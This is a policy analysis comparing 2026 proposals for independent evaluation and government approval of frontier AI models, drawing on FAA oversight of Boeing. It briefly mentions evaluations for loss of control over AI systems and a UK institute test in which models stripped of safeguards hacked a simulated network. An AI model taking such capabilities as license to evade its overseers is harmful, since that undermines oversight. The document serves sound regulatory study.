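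The most useful part of the pilot's licence for AI regulation is probably the type rating, which qualifies a pilot to fly a particular type of aircraft. An AI agent could likewise qualify for one job with a fixed set of tools, such as ranking emergency patients using read-only access to their records. The hospital's own approval could then name that agent and version, as an airline's operations specifications name each aircraft. The hospital would remain responsible for supervising the agent.

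## Who would do the checking under AI proposals

Before a government can approve an AI model, somebody has to examine it. In 2026, AI companies and members of Congress proposed several candidates, including government employees stationed inside AI companies, private evaluators hired by developers, and an industry-funded body. Congress had not passed any of the proposals by early December.

### Anthropic's proposal

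*Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that governments should model AI regulation on agencies like the FAA. Until then, Anthropic had mainly supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures, because nobody knew what form the dangers would take. Amodei now thinks the dangers are clear enough for binding rules, largely because Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, proved to be a real risk to cybersecurity. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test the most capable models, and the government could block or reverse a release. The third party could be a government agency or a private organization that the government authorizes and inspects.

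The FAA delegates most of its evaluation work, although Amodei gives it as an example of an agency that does the evaluation itself. An evaluator with no financial ties to the developer would be more independent than the Boeing employees who approved the MAX's safety documents, but would know less about the product.

Anthropic (2026) published a detailed framework alongside the essay. It would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The computing threshold is a tenth of California's, so the financial tests would do most of the work of sparing small companies. Developers would have to test their models for four risks:

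- help with biological weapons
- cyberattacks
- loss of control over the AI
- automated research that could make the other three worse

Each developer would keep running its own tests. Within six months of the law's enactment, it would also have to engage at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the developer's unredacted risk report, use its most capable models and question its staff. In a published review, the evaluator would then state whether it disagrees with the developer about the level of risk and whether the redactions in the public version were justified. The developer could protect confidential information but generally couldn't restrict anything else the evaluator published.

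The right to publish is valuable because an evaluator with doubts about a model could make them public. The Boeing unit member who had similar doubts about the MAX's sensor raised them inside the company, and the warning never reached the FAA.

The framework is weaker on who picks the evaluator, because its basic requirement leaves the choice to the developer. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may look for the least demanding evaluator. It suggests that the government could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers in high-stakes cases, or that developers could pay into a common fund.

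### When the agency can't use its own judgement

Anthropic doesn't settle on one way to block a dangerous model. In the main arrangement it describes, a government agency would read the developer's and evaluator's reports and look for four violations:

- The developer has not completed or published the required reports.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the result.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
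- The developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on further releases until the developer corrects the violation, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

Under "cabined discretion", one of the framework's optional limits on the agency, the agency could act only on the four violations and never on its own assessment of risk. Suppose the developer and its evaluator both conclude that a model gives little help with biological weapons, but government scientists find that it gives a lot. The agency couldn't use that finding to block the model. It could still argue that the evaluator was unqualified or had been rushed, but its best evidence would be about the model itself.

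Cabined discretion would let private evaluators make a judgement that the government couldn't replace with its own. The FAA has never given Boeing that much authority. It can overrule an ODA unit or take the work back, and it can refuse to certify a design it finds unsafe.

Anthropic's reason for the option is that officials might use a broad power to favour or punish particular companies. That worry is reasonable, since the June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gave no specific details of the government's security concern. But other safeguards in the framework address the same problem with fewer drawbacks. They could require the agency to treat equally capable models alike and to go to court for its remedies, with temporary orders that lapse unless a judge upholds them. Having a judge check the government's evidence seems better than forbidding the agency to use it.

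### The October draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

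Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define a safe model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the department would have to go to federal court to block a model. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, noted that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. The draft would also have overridden state laws such as California's SB 53.

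Hashim concluded that Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought the company was more afraid that the government would enforce rules against Anthropic than that it would be unable to enforce them against everyone. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the bill represented the June framework and contained "sensible policies". Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, later said that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change. He suggested that future proposals would address some of the other criticisms.

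The spokesperson's answer is only partly right. Court enforcement was one of the framework's options, but the framework also proposed standards for evaluators and ways to stop developers from seeking out lenient ones. The draft let evaluators certify themselves. The framework also opposed overriding state laws unless the federal law was at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures.

Anthropic's motives are harder to judge. The government had shut down two of the company's models four months earlier, so Anthropic's fear of arbitrary power was self-interested but also justified. Hashim also says the draft has good rules on security and the risks of automated AI research, which would presumably cost the company money. Still, Congress should be wary when a company helps design the inspection of its own products, as manufacturers did with ODA.

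### What OpenAI and Google would do

OpenAI's blueprint would have the federal government evaluate frontier models but wouldn't give it a veto over their release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department, would do the testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the testing requirement would be effective only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The blueprint also relies on private assessors, an industry that would have to be built from scratch. Because there are only about five frontier developers, the institute suggests, the government might do the assessments faster and more independently than private assessors could.

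An evaluation without a veto can still influence a developer. A company that released a model after a bad federal report would have trouble telling a court that it hadn't known of the danger. This deters companies only if victims can sue, so the blueprint depends heavily on liability for severe harm. According to the institute, OpenAI covers that liability in a single principle and leaves others to turn it into a workable standard.

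Google and Demis Hassabis, who heads the company's AI laboratory, have proposed a body that the industry would fund. A shared fund has an advantage over individual contracts because a tester who fails one company's model doesn't lose that company's fee. But the body would examine the same companies that fund it, and together they could keep its budget small or its managers friendly. The fund would be safer if the law fixed what each developer must pay and the government appointed the people in charge.

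### Company employees or hired outsiders

Aviation mostly delegates checking to employees of the regulated company, while most of the AI proposals would delegate it to an outside organization. The two kinds of checker have different weaknesses.

A Boeing unit member knows the design well and can walk over to the engineer who drew it. The danger is that Boeing also decides the unit member's pay and promotion, so when Congress tightened delegation in 2020, it concentrated on protecting individual members.

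An outside evaluator may depend on the developer for its contract, much as an employee depends on it for promotion. There are so few frontier developers that an evaluator with two of them as clients could lose half its income by displeasing one. Protecting individual employees does little to reduce this financial pressure. The regulator would have to control the contract, for example by assigning the evaluator, fixing the fee in advance and barring the developer from ending the contract early without the regulator's consent.

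Developers can also shop around for a lenient evaluator, which Boeing can't do with the FAA. Suppose each evaluator has a 70% chance of spotting a dangerous flaw, independently of the others. If the regulator assigns one evaluator, the flaw gets through 30% of the time. If the developer can quietly try three and submit only the most favourable report, it gets through about 66% of the time. Real evaluators would use similar tests and tend to miss the same flaws, so developers would gain less from shopping around, but regulators would also gain less from a second opinion.

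A ban on hiding reports would stop this kind of shopping, but a developer could still learn over the years which evaluators are easiest to please and openly hire one of them.

### Licensed evaluators and the FRONTIER Act

Under an approach called regulatory markets, the government licenses private evaluators, which compete for developers' business. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues for this approach. Testers can learn a lot by attacking a model, but they still can't tell when they have tested it enough to call it safe. Somebody has to keep inventing better tests as models improve. The strongest independent work comes from a few small organizations, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which depend on whatever access they can negotiate. A licensed market would bring them money, talent and competitors.

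This is a good argument for funding more research on testing, but a less convincing one for letting developers choose their evaluators, because evaluators competing for customers have an incentive to offer whatever those customers want. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Licensing can exclude the worst evaluators, but a developer can still choose the most lenient licensed one.

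The FRONTIER Act would create such a market. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it with four cosponsors on 23 July 2026, seven weeks after its first draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The details below come from the July text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

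Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years would have to hire a licensed evaluator. To get a licence, an evaluator would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its testing methods for approval. Once hired, the evaluator could see unredacted records, question staff and examine systems. It would have to report at least every six months, and within seven days if it learned that an earlier favourable finding no longer held.

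Each report would go to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't suppress or soften a bad one before the government saw it. By contrast, the FAA received only a late summary of Boeing's hazard assessment for MCAS. The act would also cover risks from models that a developer uses only internally.

The evaluator would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Aviation regulators don't let a manufacturer offset a higher chance of a crash with lower fuel use. Under the act, an evaluator might have to weigh faster drug discovery against a small chance of thousands of deaths. Two honest evaluators could reach very different answers, and developers would have good reason to hire the more optimistic one.

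To counter this, the act revokes an evaluator's licence if models it has verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. But the government might not find out for a long time. Suppose a careless evaluator allows the annual chance of a catastrophe to rise from 1% to 2%. There would still be about an 82% chance of no catastrophe in ten years, in which case the evaluator would look as good as a careful one. The government could order another assessment to reproduce the findings, but a licensed evaluator would do that one too, so officials would still need enough skill to choose between two private opinions.

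A new under secretary of commerce would be in charge. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the July text creates the post in a single line among the definitions, although its holder would have to write rules for developers' safety frameworks, license evaluators and decide which changes to a model need a new assessment. The text lets the under secretary raise the thresholds for coverage but gives no power to lower them, which would be needed if dangerous models became cheaper to train.

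The act's emergency powers are better designed. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model on the government's own finding of an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The secretary would have to state the reasons for each order and the conditions for lifting it, much as an airworthiness directive identifies the hazard and the repair. The June order against Anthropic included neither. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order.

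### The MONITOR and SAFE AI bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists FRONTIER as one of three serious bills on frontier AI, along with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The July version of FRONTIER, however, would have stopped states from adding their own rules on frontier audits and incident reports.

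MONITOR is the closest to a type certificate, because a developer would need government approval before releasing an advanced model. In September, Schiff praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026), but the bill relies on independent verification organizations for the testing. The government would make the final decision largely on evidence from others, as the FAA did with MCAS. An approval is worth much more if the officials who grant it can repeat some of the tests.

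Hashim and colleagues say that MONITOR would in effect make the Trump administration's current practice official. In mid-2026, OpenAI showed the government its new models before launch and, at the government's request, released them only to a small group of partners. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch of GPT-5.6. Informal approval can be quick, but a developer that complies with a request has no decision to appeal. A statute would at least tell developers what they had to prove.

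The SAFE AI draft goes further than the other two bills and is the only one with sponsors from both parties. Its sponsors, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, released an outline on 19 November and the draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Jacobs says in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn’t be the exception."

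The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft comes closest to the binding government standards and mandatory independent audits that ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups asked Senate leaders for in September. FRONTIER sets no binding federal safety standards.

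CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities, or require a certain amount of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The FAA's cap on 737 production similarly limited the pace of work until Boeing could show that its production was under control.

Embedded evaluators would have some of the advantages of Boeing's unit members, since they would see the work as it happened and get to know the staff. But the company wouldn't decide their pay. The main danger is that they might come to see things the company's way, as House investigators said the FAA had with Boeing. Moving evaluators between companies every few years would help, though some of their knowledge wouldn't carry over from one company to the next.

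The plan doesn't need a huge workforce. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing during the MAX's certification had 24 engineers, which was too few. Putting three times as many in each of five AI companies would take 360 people. Recruiting them may be harder than funding the positions, because AI companies pay the same experts far more than the government does.

Hashim and colleagues think the draft's biggest problem is time, because most of its measures would start only after 18 months, though the secretary's emergency powers would start almost at once. The July version of FRONTIER was hardly faster. It gave the government 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers up to a year to hire an evaluator after the first one got a licence. Even if that licence came on the day the rules were due, a developer could wait about 18 months after enactment.

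### What outside checkers see now

A White House group called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Hashim and colleagues. Some developers have already given outsiders access. The most informative example so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November.

Anthropic gave METR access to internal data so that it could estimate how quickly the company's models were improving. METR concluded that the models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. Nobody could have worked this out from public information. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed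 up.

Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a description of what makes AI research faster would help its competitors. But because of the redactions, outside readers have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points. Under the July text of FRONTIER, the government could demand the unredacted assessment and its supporting material. That seems a sensible compromise, since officials could check the reasoning without revealing it to rival companies.

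METR also reviewed the risk report that Anthropic published in August and found that it understated the acceleration. Anthropic's framework says evaluators should publish this kind of disagreement, and the review shows that an outsider can contradict a company that has given it access. It doesn't show what would happen at a company with more to hide, which could refuse access. METR also had no power to stop anything, whereas if an FAA engineer finds that a safety assessment understates a hazard, the manufacturer has to resolve the matter before it gets a certificate.

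The British government tests some AI models itself. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both OpenAI models had broken into its most difficult simulated company network in every completed run. The institute tested the models without their safeguards, so the results show what an attacker could do after bypassing the safeguards or stealing the weights. It concluded that they supported OpenAI's own rating of the models as "Critical" for cyber risk.

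The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because nobody was defending the network and a setup mistake gave the models extra access at the start. The institute disclosed both facts. Even so, its staff had built a test that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never passed, and they could check a developer's risk rating against their own evidence. The FAA lacked such independent evidence when it accepted Boeing's rating of an MCAS failure as less than catastrophic. However, the institute published its report after OpenAI had released both models, so the report could inform users but not affect the release.

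### The arrangements compared

The table compares each arrangement against the safeguards that Congress and the FAA added to delegation after the MAX crashes. The first row shows the current ODA system, and the FRONTIER row is based on the July text.

| Arrangement | Who appoints and pays the checker | Access to information | Protection from pressure | Skill inside government | What the government never delegates |
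|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODA since the 2020 Act | The manufacturer chooses and pays; the FAA approves each person | Manufacturer must disclose dangerous systems and later changes | Penalties for managers who interfere | Real expertise, but too few people | Type certificates, special conditions and exemptions |
| Anthropic's framework | Developer engages the evaluator; random assignment and pooled pay are optional | Good: unredacted reports, the best models and answers from staff | Evaluator can publish its criticism | A long-term goal | Penalties, though one option bars the agency from using its own risk assessment |
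| OpenAI's blueprint | Private assessors and federal testers | Useful only if CAISI has the people and tools to examine it | Better for federal testers than for assessors who need clients | Depends on CAISI's budget | No veto to keep |
| Google's industry-funded body | The industry pays | Would need a legal right to records | No single paymaster, but every funder is a regulated company | Could drain into the new body | Would need a law reserving the final decision |
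| FRONTIER | Developer hires a licensed evaluator | Very good: records, staff and systems | Licence requires independence, but the developer chooses | Weak: one line creates the office | Licensing and emergency orders |
| MONITOR | Independent verification organizations | Has to be enough to justify an approval | Weak if developers choose the verifier | Needed to question the verifier's report | Approval of each release |
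| SAFE AI | Government evaluators | Very good: they work inside the company | Company doesn't control their careers, but they could grow too close to it | Strong, if the government can recruit | Safety standards, testing and the power to block |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic let METR in | Good for METR, poor for the public | METR published its disagreement | Adds none | No government decision involved |
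| UK AI Security Institute | The British government | Good: models without safeguards | Doesn't depend on developers for its income | Strong on cyberattacks | Its own tests |

On paper, SAFE AI does best, because its evaluators would work inside the company without being paid by it. It also requires the most from the government, which would have to hire and keep people who could earn much more at the companies they inspect. If the government failed, inexperienced evaluators could end up working among experts who knew far more than they did.

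FRONTIER would be easier to staff and has the most detailed rules on access. Its worst weakness would also be easy to fix. Congress could keep the licensed evaluators but have the regulator assign them, and developers could pay a fixed fee into a common fund. That would remove most of the evaluators' reason to be lenient, and the government would need only enough experts to repeat a sample of the tests.
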